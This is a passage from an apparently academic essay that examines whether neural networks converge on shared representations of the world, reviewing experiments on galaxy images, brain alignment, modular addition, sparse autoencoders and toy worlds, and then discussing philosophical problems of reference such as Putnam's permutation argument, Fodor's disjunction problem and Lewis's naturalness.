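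Larger models generally recovered these properties better. Within a family, pairs of models that recovered them better also shared more nearest neighbours, with rank correlations of about 0.7 in each of the three surveys. CKA showed no such trend. In another test, Borrell and colleagues took the vectors of 21 pairs of models and removed the directions that carry the three properties. The agreement fell in every pair, but it did not fall when they removed random directions instead.

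Several of these models had trained on versions of ImageNet, so they might agree about galaxies because they had learned similar ways of processing images. To rule this out, Borrell and colleagues compared the image models with Specformer, a model trained on galaxy spectra, which record the brightness of a galaxy at each wavelength. Image models that recovered more physics also shared more neighbours with Specformer, even after controlling for model size. The researchers call this direct evidence that the underlying astrophysics produces the convergence.

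This comparison is among the best evidence so far for the world hypothesis, but it has weaknesses. Borrell and colleagues write that Specformer was never trained on images, yet their table of models lists its training as contrastive. If that training paired spectra with images, the comparison would not be independent. They also say that images and spectra share essentially no low-level statistics. But the colours in an image are a rough measure of the same light that a spectrum measures in finer detail, so the models could have similar representations of the light without representing the mass or age of the stars that emit it.

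Agreement did not rise consistently with size in every model family. It rose in 51 of 69 comparisons for the other models but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. DINOv3 was then left out of the remaining tests.

The galaxy data also contain a real selection effect like the one in the dogs and balls example. The directions for mass and redshift had a consistent relation to each other across the models. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to distant galaxies looking fainter. Telescopes detect only the brightest and most massive of them, so mass appears to rise with distance in the sample. The networks share this pattern, but it comes largely from how telescopes collect data.

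### Brains

Agreement between brains and networks does not fully avoid the problem of shared data. Brains do not learn from the image collections and web pages used to train networks, but people took those photographs and wrote those texts. A volunteer who reads sentences in a scanner belongs to the same species, and often the same culture, as the people who produced the training data.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's vectors to brain activity and measured how well it predicted new activity. Such a map can predict well even if the model's vectors and the brain activity have different geometries, because it can stretch some directions and ignore others.

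López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, though their findings on model size and training data are mixed. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, did almost as well as models trained on billions. If more data kept bringing models closer to a picture of the world that brains already have, we would expect their match with brain activity to keep improving.

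Changing the kind of training data is more informative than changing the amount. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch on ten million images each, of either human-centred scenes, cells or satellite views. All three sets record the world, but only the first shows it roughly as people see it. If the model trained on human-centred scenes matched human brains best, the match would depend on the kind of scene that both the brain and the network have seen. We still would not know whether the objects in those scenes or the photographers' habits were responsible.

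Comparing species can help answer this question. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues that compared responses to 92 pictures of objects in human brains and macaque visual cortex. Pictures that evoked similar responses in one species tended to do so in the other. Macaques don't use human language, so it can't explain their side of the agreement. But humans and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor, much as two models can share an architecture.

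### Worlds with a known answer

In an artificial world, researchers know the structure that produced the data and can change it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as such a world. Small transformers learned seven geometric tasks about the cities, such as giving the distance between two of them or deciding whether two line segments cross. The transformers received only arbitrary labels for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates.

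Networks each trained on a single task developed very different geometries. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet. Even networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights varied considerably. All of the networks had the same design and learned from the same world without any human descriptions, and those that learned their task reached high accuracy. So learning from the same world, even with high accuracy, is not enough to produce a shared geometry.

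Networks trained on several tasks agreed much more than single-task networks. Park compared networks whose sets of tasks did not overlap, and their average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers when each had learned two or three tasks. Their training examples shared only the city labels and the underlying map. The labels cannot explain the rise, because the single-task networks used the same ones. This is good evidence that a common world can produce agreement between networks with different data, as the multitask scaling hypothesis predicts. But Park did not vary the architecture, so the result does not show that a common world would be enough without shared training methods.

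Another experiment suggests that even a network with a good map does not use it for everything. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using examples from one task at a time. After training on angles, the network could also handle the new cities to a significant degree in the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could handle them only in the distance task.

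*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a block to push. Each network combined a fixed vision model with a trainable predictor. As training went on, predictors attached to different transformer-based vision models came to share more neighbours with a reference network. Agreement usually fell when training began and then often recovered, so the predictors did not simply copy this similarity from the vision models. A predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of vision model, stayed far from the reference.

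This experiment can't show which of the three hypotheses is right. Within each environment, all the predictors learned from the same recordings, with the same objective and design, so all three hypotheses predict that the predictors should become more alike. Better performance doesn't explain the similarity either. In the maze, the ResNet version reached its goal in 76% of trials and three larger versions of DINOv2 did so in 72 to 74%, but the DINOv2 versions were much closer to the reference.

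Neither study changes the world while keeping everything else the same, the comparison that could count most clearly against the world hypothesis. Researchers could easily do this with Park's cities by keeping the labels, tasks and network design but shuffling which coordinates belong to which label. Networks trained on the same shuffled map should still agree with one another, but not with networks trained on the real map. If they also agreed with networks trained on the real map, the cause would have to be the labels, the tasks or the design. Nobody can shuffle the world behind photographs and captions in this way, so researchers studying vision and language models have to rely on records that people influenced as little as possible.

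## How much of the agreement comes from architecture and training?

Most networks that researchers compare share methods as well as data. They learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If these methods tend to produce the same solutions, networks could agree even where nothing in the world explains the agreement. Untrained networks provide a baseline, since any similarity between them comes from their design and their inputs.

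### Before training

A layer with random weights and many units roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two untrained networks that receive the same photographs will both reflect which photographs have similar pixels. Training may change these similarities very little in the early layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of a ten-layer image classifier and found a CKA slightly above 0.8 at the first layer. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports values close to 1 for first layers, even in networks trained until they fit their data perfectly.

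The same paper discusses a 2020 study by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, which used RSA and found only moderate or low similarity between trained and untrained networks. But trained networks were still more similar to untrained ones than to networks trained on a different task. The arrangement that gradient descent produces therefore depends on what the network learns.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models align 30 to 100 times more strongly than randomly initialised ones, and concludes that the effect comes from learning rather than architecture. Because the maximum score is 1, the untrained models must have scored about 0.03 or less, and dividing by such a small number easily gives a large ratio. The comparison also rules out architecture only as the sole cause, so architecture could still influence what a network learns.

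*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) also corrects for the inputs. It removes from each network's table of similarities the part that the similarities among the raw inputs predict, then compares what is left. For example, if two networks' tables correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with the table for the raw inputs, the corrected correlation between the networks is about 0.61. If both tables correlated at 0.9 with the inputs' table, a correlation of 0.81 between them would fall to zero. In tests on networks with different random starting weights, the corrected score still identified the corresponding layer as the most similar one, so the inputs alone did not explain the similarity between these networks.

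### A narrow range of designs

Huh and colleagues concede that one pressure towards similarity is the preference for designs that suit the available chips, which Sara Hooker named the "hardware lottery". Their own sample covered a narrow range, since 49 of their 78 vision models were the same small network, ResNet-18, trained with the same contrastive objective on different image collections.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that robotics has not converged to the same degree as vision and language. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, and its slow, expensive hardware limits the amount of data. We would expect a field to converge once it settles on a method if shared methods cause convergence, or once it has enough data if the world causes it. Vision and language acquired standard methods and huge datasets at about the same time, so their history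 does not show which explanation is right.

A small comparison of language models gives more direct evidence that design matters. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that process text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which each word can also draw on the words after it. CKA was consistently higher among the three than between any of them and FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted it better than training organisation or data source did. The neighbour score did not separate the two groups. Because FLAN-T5 was the only model of its kind in the comparison, the difference could also come from its training objective or data, as the paper acknowledges.

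### Features that training prefers

Training can also favour some input features over others that are just as useful. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs, and matched the features' roles in the task. Features that were simpler to compute or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the networks' vectors, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well.

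This matters for any score that gives more weight to large variations. Suppose a simple feature accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two networks, and the other 10% comes from a complex feature that is entirely different in each. Their CKA is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Now suppose both networks represent the same two features, but one feature accounts for 90% of the variation in the first network and the other accounts for 90% in the second. Their CKA is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, even though both networks contain the same information.

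A shared preference for simple features could therefore produce high similarity scores between networks even if all their complex features differ. It might also explain part of the agreement on coarse structure, if broad categories are easier to learn than fine ones. The categories could still be real, in which case the networks would have learned them from the data and the preference would explain why they dominate the vectors.

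### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers often use modular addition to see whether equally successful networks work in the same way. It works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the paper describes two ways of using such a circle to add.

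The first method, called the clock, adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1.

The second method, called the pizza, uses the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of half past twelve. For 9 and 4, it lies in the opposite direction. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 on the dial therefore lie on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line, like a cut through a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but different sums. A network can reduce such errors by using several circles that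 order the numbers differently.

For inputs a and b, the two methods score a possible answer c as follows:

clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily.

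Zhong and colleagues found signs of the pizza method in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they restricted the network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. A standard transformer's behavior was closer to the clock method. As they gradually turned attention on, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched later. All of these networks added perfectly, but small changes in design seemed to determine which method they used.

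Many runs used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular arrangements. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and lists seven studies that report it, including the one by Zhong and colleagues.

### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units with the same frequency responds to a set of candidate answers, and only the correct answer fits all the groups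 well. This description held for transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

McCracken and colleagues' description of how networks add implies that a network needs only a few frequencies and that their number grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. These predictions could have failed, but measurements over a wide range of sizes confirmed them. This is evidence that the agreement doesn't come merely from describing the networks so abstractly that any two that add correctly would count as doing the same thing.

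Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputing that the two kinds of network differ much even in their geometry. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group of units in the first layer after attention. Plotted along those directions, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as the pizza method requires. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

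However, the two published networks differed in their outputs. The pizza network's score for the correct answer depended more on the distance between the two inputs than the clock network's did. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence, the pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that when a network keeps the vectors of its two inputs side by side instead of adding them, the input pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, rather than a disc. The torus needs four directions. They regard it as the same solution in a broader sense, because flattening it in the right way produces the disc. Flattening loses information, though, because pairs that are far apart on the torus can end up together at the centre of the disc. A perfect disc and a perfect torus with the same frequency have a CKA of only 0.71.

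Networks can also form the same shape but place different numbers next to each other. In the published pizza network, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 on a circle with frequency 17, while in the clock network they are 14 and 45 on a circle with frequency 21. The sums are unaffected because the two arrangements differ only by multiplying every number by the same factor, which preserves all the relations of modular addition. Each such relabelling is an automorphism of the task, and which one a network learns depends only on its random starting weights. Both papers undo the relabelling before they compare networks.

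Without that step, the networks would look quite different from each other. If two networks each had three equally large circles, with frequencies chosen at random from the 29 distinct ones, the CKA between their vectors for the 59 numbers would average about 0.1. Networks that use the same method can therefore have a low similarity score. The example also shows that networks trained the same way may not represent the same inputs as neighbours when the task doesn't favour any particular neighbours.

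### Features that depend on the random start

Researchers often study a language model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and people can often describe what activates them, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. Some researchers hope the dictionary will list the concepts the model actually uses.

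Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder learns a unique dictionary of features. They trained two sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

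More runs did not produce a complete list of features either. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

The result shows that one set of vectors can be divided into features in several ways, and that a readable list of features need not match the features the model uses. It does not show that separately trained language models differ, because all these autoencoders describe the same network.

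The differences may also matter less than the percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. With a similar threshold, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

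Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same region of the space. The autoencoders seem to find the same region but divide it differently, just as two surveyors can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, neither more correct than the other. This fits how most similarity scores work, since they ignore rotations and so do not depend on the choice of axes.

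### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce exactly the same output but came from different kinds of search. It uses images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network generates each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Random changes to the network's weights and connections created new pictures, and over many generations one lineage produced a picture of a skull.

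Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, and used gradient descent to train a conventional network to produce the same picture. Each hidden unit has a value at every position in the picture, so they could display it as an image and see how a network builds up the skull. The evolved network mostly represented each regularity once and reused it. The conventional network split the same information among unconnected parts, and features that should have been independent affected one another. Varying the weights changed recognisable aspects of the picture much more readily in the evolved networks than in the conventional ones.

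The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so their behaviour cannot explain their internal differences. This is good evidence that the search method affects which representations a network develops. Networks trained by gradient descent may therefore resemble one another partly because gradient descent tends to produce certain kinds of representations.

Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and do not claim that every use of gradient descent has this effect. Each of their networks also produces only one picture, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in networks that must perform many tasks. A network that had to draw thousands of related skulls might have to reuse its parts. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that good performance guarantees a particular representation, but it does not test the multitask scaling hypothesis.

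### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can predict very accurately without learning the structure that scientists consider most important. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted new trajectories well. To test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they adapted it to new tasks and examined how it extrapolated. A network that relied on Newton's theory should treat two situations alike if the theory describes them by the same state. The transformer showed little tendency to do so. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a law of gravitation that made no physical sense.

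One can reply that the network could predict orbits without Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, and an accurate description of the ellipses is enough to predict where a planet will be next. The network may have learned something real about orbits that differs from what a physicist would look for. Its failure on forces also shows that the law was hard to extract with a little extra training, but does not show that nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

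Either way, two such networks could agree closely, and their agreement would be evidence about the shape of orbits but not about gravity. The information needed for the law was available, since three successive positions of a planet are enough to estimate its acceleration, but their training did not favour organising it in Newton's way.

### Does a preference for simplicity lead to the truth?

Huh and colleagues attribute part of the convergence to a bias toward simple solutions. This bias could count for or against the world hypothesis, because it may help networks form accurate representations but could also lead them to the same inaccurate one.

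Suppose that two rules fit all the available data, and that training picks the simpler one 90% of the time, whichever is true. Two independently trained networks will then choose the same rule with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If we believed beforehand that the simple rule is true in 80% of such cases, this preference gives a single network a 74% chance of being right, compared with 50% for one that chooses at random. But if a hundred networks all choose the simple rule, we should still give it a probability of 80%, the same as before, because they would be just as likely to choose it if it were false.

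The world would also have to be simple in the same sense as the networks' solutions, and what is simple for a network depends on its architecture. Attention makes multiplication easier for a network, which is how Zhong and colleagues explain the switch between the clock and pizza algorithms. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but the transformer trained on orbits did not learn it. Even if the basic laws of nature are simple by every standard, the resemblance between dogs and wolves may not be.

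There is also evidence that the preference suits the world to some degree. Countless solutions fit any training set but fail on new data, yet trained networks often do well on new data, so their preferences must match some regularities in what the data record. Research fashion also depends partly on the world, because researchers tend to keep designs that work. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits a world where a dog on the left of a photograph looks much like a dog on the right. If two such networks agree, their agreement may come partly from a fact about the world that their designers built in. But success on new data only tests a network's predictions, and the skull and orbit experiments show how much networks can differ inside even when their outputs are accurate.

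### What different designs add

Agreement between networks with different architectures or objectives rules out causes specific to one of them. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yamini Bansal and colleagues, who stitched together image networks trained with and without labels and found them closely aligned, although a successful stitch is weak evidence of shared information. Huh and colleagues also cite work on "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. These results make it unlikely that the agreement comes only from the labels or from one architecture.

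*The Platonic Defense* cites Mahaut and Baroni's finding that layers at similar depths are usually the most alike across vision models. But networks trained as classifiers discard more of an image's low-level detail in their later layers, and transformers change their representations more gradually than convolutional networks do. So agreement at one depth does not mean that two networks process an image in the same way.

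Shared methods cannot fully explain why vision and language models agree. A language model starts with a random vector for every word or piece of a word. If someone swapped "wolf" and "truck" throughout its training text, the same network would learn just as well, and the two words would swap places in its space. Nothing in the architecture or gradient descent makes the model place "wolf" rather than "truck" near "dog". If it does so and its arrangement matches a vision model's, the match must come from their data. Shared methods can still determine how strongly networks represent the pattern and how they space the items.

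The argument is weaker for two vision models, because similar pixels already give them a common starting point and comparing them doesn't require matching pictures with words. Shared methods may therefore explain more of the fine agreement within a modality than of the coarse agreement between modalities. To measure how much shared methods contribute, researchers would need to compare conventional networks with networks that learn many tasks from the same data without gradient descent. Picbreeder's evolved networks learned without gradient descent, but they learned only one task.

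## Can convergence decide between isomorphic targets?

Even if researchers proved that structure in the world causes separately trained networks to agree, we would still have to show what the networks' states are about. One geometry can fit several targets equally well, so we have to ask whether finding it in many networks gives any reason to prefer one of those targets.

### Matches can be chained

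If we follow one isomorphism with another, the result is a third isomorphism. Suppose that f matches a network's vectors with the things in a target T, and that φ matches the things in T with those in a rival target T′. Following f with φ then matches the network with T′. A second network that matches T through its own pairing, g, matches T′ in the same way:

network 1 → T → T′

network 2 → T → T′

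Every network that mirrors T therefore also mirrors T′, so agreement among even a thousand networks cannot be evidence for T over T′. In the ring example, φ pairs the four friends with the four seasons.

Agreement excludes targets with a different structure. If many networks settle on the ring, they do not mirror a group in which everybody knows everybody. But agreement cannot distinguish between isomorphic targets.

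Real networks match a target only roughly, which lets in more rivals. Let d measure how badly two structures fit after the best possible matching. If d behaves like an ordinary distance, then

d(network, T′) ≤ d(network, T) + d(T, T′).

If a network's error relative to T is 0.30, and T and T′ differ by 0.01, its error relative to T′ is at most 0.31. One such network therefore gives little evidence for choosing between them. More networks can help, because independent errors partly cancel, and the small difference between the targets may become detectable. Errors that the networks share do not cancel, and if T and T′ are exactly isomorphic, there is no difference to detect.

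This problem is closely related to the permutation argument in philosophy of language, which Hilary Putnam popularised. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, illustrates it with an interpretation of English on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. Each predicate is also reinterpreted, so that it applies to a thing exactly when it ordinarily applies to that thing's partner. "Billy is a person" is still true, since it now means that the Taj Mahal's partner is a person. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too.

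The same trick works on a network. We can read the dog vectors as standing for trucks and the truck vectors as standing for dogs, and count two things as alike when the things they were swapped with are alike. The distances between vectors then fit this new relation of likeness as well as they fit the ordinary one. This works for any structure, however irregular, but it relies on a very odd relation, much as Newman's objection to Russell did. Anyone who wants to exclude the swapped reading has to explain why that relation does not count.

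### What one-to-one recording guarantees

Huh and colleagues derived their shared table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) by assuming that each modality records every event one-to-one. For two events a and b, with pictures x and descriptions y, the proof arrives at

PMI(a, b) = f(xₐ) · f(x_b) − c₁ = g(yₐ) · g(y_b) − c₂,

where f and g are the vision and language networks and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

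Because equality is symmetric, the vision network's table is an equally good table of the events, the descriptions and the pictures themselves, even though the network has never received any text. The assumption that makes the networks agree therefore also makes pictures, words and events equally good candidates for what the networks represent.

We find more candidates if we follow the causes back. Suppose, in the town with the camera and the diarist, the air pressure determines the weather, the weather determines the light that reaches the camera, and the light determines the picture. If no step loses information, pressure, weather, light and picture all have the same PMI table, so we can't tell from the table that the network represents the weather rather than one of the other three.

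The candidate targets become easier to tell apart when recordings lose information. If the diarist writes "bad" for both rain and wind, the vision network no longer fits the diary, because it separates the two. But the networks also agree less with each other. The proof guarantees perfect agreement only when the candidate targets are perfectly interchangeable.

One-to-one recording is also a weak requirement, because anyone can meet it by recoding. Koepke and colleagues point out that one could write an image's pixel values as text, or render a caption as an image. Either step preserves all the information but destroys the properties that make pictures or words useful to a learner. The one-to-one assumption still treats a photograph of a sunset and a page listing its pixel values as equally good observations of the sunset.

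Huh and colleagues partly anticipate the difficulty. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, and suggest in a footnote that this may be closer to what Plato intended, since some scholars think that in the allegory of the cave he rejects any notion of a true state of the world. The joint distribution of the indices would then be "*itself* the platonic reality". On this reading, convergence doesn't have to decide between isomorphic targets, because the hypothesis is only about the pattern they share. But it also doesn't imply that any state is about rain, only that the state corresponds to an index shared by the rain, its picture and its description.

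Ramidi and Scharp find it unclear what Huh and colleagues mean by a model of the world. They argue that the probability distribution over events cannot be such a model, because it generates the events rather than representing them, so it is not the kind of thing representations could converge to. Knowledge of the distribution would be a representation, but that requires explaining in what sense a network knows the distribution. The best answer they find in Huh and colleagues' argument is that this knowledge consists in having vectors that reproduce the PMI table. This answer is clear, but it does not break any of the ties between isomorphic targets.

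### Letting causes decide

The obvious reply is that T helped produce the networks and T′ did not. An artist drawing the four friends would have left out a line if A and B had never met, but would have made the same drawing if the year had five seasons. This is an excellent reason to think the drawing is about the friends, but it depends on the drawing's history, and convergence matters only as evidence about that history.

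Suppose two distant towns have weather with exactly the same statistics, and a network trained in each town develops representations that match the other's perfectly. If causes determine what a state is about, each network represents its own town's weather, so networks can converge completely without sharing a target. Conversely, a network with an unusual design might organize its states unlike any other network's and still represent the first town's weather.

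On Ramidi and Scharp's own causal account of meaning, texts and images are about the things that were involved, in the right way, in creating them. In their example, one person photographs a dog and another describes the same dog. The photograph and the description are processed separately into vectors in two networks, and the vectors align because both began with the dog.

Convergence is more useful in this example than in that of the two towns. The causal chain behind the photograph runs from the dog through light and a sensor to a grid of pixels, while the chain behind the description runs from the dog through an eye and a brain to a sentence. If a vision model and a language model agree because of a common cause, that cause cannot be the grid of pixels, which belongs to only one chain. Agreement across modalities therefore favours causes in the world over causes close to either network,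 and one network alone could not provide this evidence.

However, besides the dog, both chains depend on the light it reflected and on the interest that made two people attend to it. If the second person had written the description from the photograph, the chains would share the photograph too.

Ramidi and Scharp apply their view to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would not understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could compute vectors for its own images, search for a transformation that aligns them with the islanders' words, as in unpaired matching, and eventually produce an image of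 a coconut without having seen one.

Their reply works only if the octopus already knows what the vectors in one of the spaces refer to. Alignment can then carry reference from that space to the other, but it cannot supply the initial reference. If the sea floor contained things arranged in the same pattern as coconuts, palms and boats, the octopus could find an equally good transformation and match words to the wrong things.

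Isaac adds that we should accept a claim of isomorphism only if something, such as the optics of a camera, produces the match. Isaac gives the example of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring from the eye carried some kind of structured map, but not which features of the scene it preserved. They tried light spots, dark spots and pictures without success. Then somebody pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to edges at particular orientations.

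Hubel and Wiesel had to look for a structure that fitted the cell's firing among the features that could reach the cell through the cat's eye. This causal mechanism rules out duplicates of the scene elsewhere in the universe, which no amount of agreement between cats could have done. But many features of the scene were still candidates, and Hubel and Wiesel could only find out which one mattered by changing the scene.

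### Which cause, and what counts as a mistake?

Landau and Keren base their main objection on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which concerns the possible targets that a state's causal history doesn't rule out. When a horse in poor light causes the state that dogs normally cause, we want to call it a mistake. But if a state is about whatever causes it, this state is about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the observer has made no mistake. A theory that rules out misrepresentation also can't use accuracy to distinguish one representation from another.

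Convergence does not help decide between isomorphic targets. Suppose that two networks both place the same dim photographs of horses among the dogs. Their tables of similarities may match exactly, whether the state is about dogs and both networks are wrong, or about dogs-or-dim-horses and both are right. Landau and Keren conclude, it seems correctly, that comparing kernels cannot settle what a state is about. Similarity scores are meant to compare networks with one another, not with the world, so this is not a defect in them.

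Landau and Keren try to solve the problem by appealing to function. According to the teleosemantic theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. In the classical versions, this function comes from evolution, since the state exists today only because it successfully guided the behaviour of ancestors. Mistakes are then possible again, because a horse can trigger a state whose function is to indicate dogs.

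Networks have no such ancestors. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises the same difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, which has no history. On a strictly evolutionary theory, none of the duplicate's states would be about anything. Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true at first, but argues that its states would acquire content once it learned from feedback and settled into successful ways of acting. Training is a kind of learning from feedback, so by Shea's standard a network's states might have content too.

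Landau and Keren also stress what the rest of the system does with a state. If later layers turn the state into the label "dog", and training penalised that label for horses, we can say the network makes a mistake about the dim horse. This approach works fairly well for an image classifier.

It works less well for a language model, whose training rewards predicting the next word. The function of its state for "dog" may be to track how people use the word rather than to track dogs. A defender could reply that the state helps with prediction only because what people write about dogs depends on what dogs do. Both answers have some appeal, and deciding between them would require a more detailed theory.

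If function does determine content, convergence matters even less. Vision and language models perform different tasks, so their states might be about different things even if their geometries were identical. Landau and Keren question whether it makes sense to assess content apart from any task. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which traces how the parts of a network affect one another, as a better way to find out what its states do.

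Landau and Keren also claim support from Gröger and colleagues' calibration results, which do not provide it. They describe the results as a proof that larger models have more spurious correlations "between model activations and target properties", and suggest that the disjunction problem therefore has practical consequences. But Gröger and colleagues studied chance similarity between two networks, which grows with the width of the layers and the number of layers compared, and their calculation includes no property of the world. Shuffling the inputs removes accidental similarity, but the disjunction problem concerns real connections, so two networks could have a calibrated score of 1 and still both group dimly lit horses with dogs. Landau and Keren's argument from Fodor does not need this support.

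### Does nature mark out some targets?

A different proposal is that something about the targets themselves breaks the tie. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) responds to an argument that an ideal scientific theory could not be false. If only our intention that our whole theory be true fixed what our words refer to, then almost any theory would be true of almost any world under some interpretation. Lewis, who credits Newman with an early version of the argument, accepted that this follows and concluded that something else must constrain reference.

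Putnam called any such constraint "just more theory". If someone says that words refer to their causes, we can add that sentence to the theory and reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Lewis replied that this confuses making our account of the constraint true with satisfying the constraint, and that a correct interpretation has to do both.

A language model may learn from philosophy books that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs caused people to use the word. Those sentences add vectors and distances to the model's geometry, and a rival target can match these too. If causes matter to reference, the relevant cause is the actual influence of dogs on the text, whether or not any sentence describes it.

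Lewis's preferred constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill, is that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what our words refer to. Most classes are arbitrary collections, but a minority follow the "joints in nature", with boundaries that depend on objective sameness and difference. Lewis ranks the class of silver things as more eligible than the class of metal things, the green things lower, and the "grue" things, whose definition is deliberately awkward, lower still. Even these rank far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. The best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against making what we say true.

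The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that this naturalness favours some referents over others that are equally good candidates "in purely formal respects". It would exclude the reading that swaps Billy with the Taj Mahal, because under that reading the predicates pick out strange classes. Williams argues that the idea follows from Lewis's general view that a theory is simpler if we can frame it in more natural terms, and so is not ad hoc.

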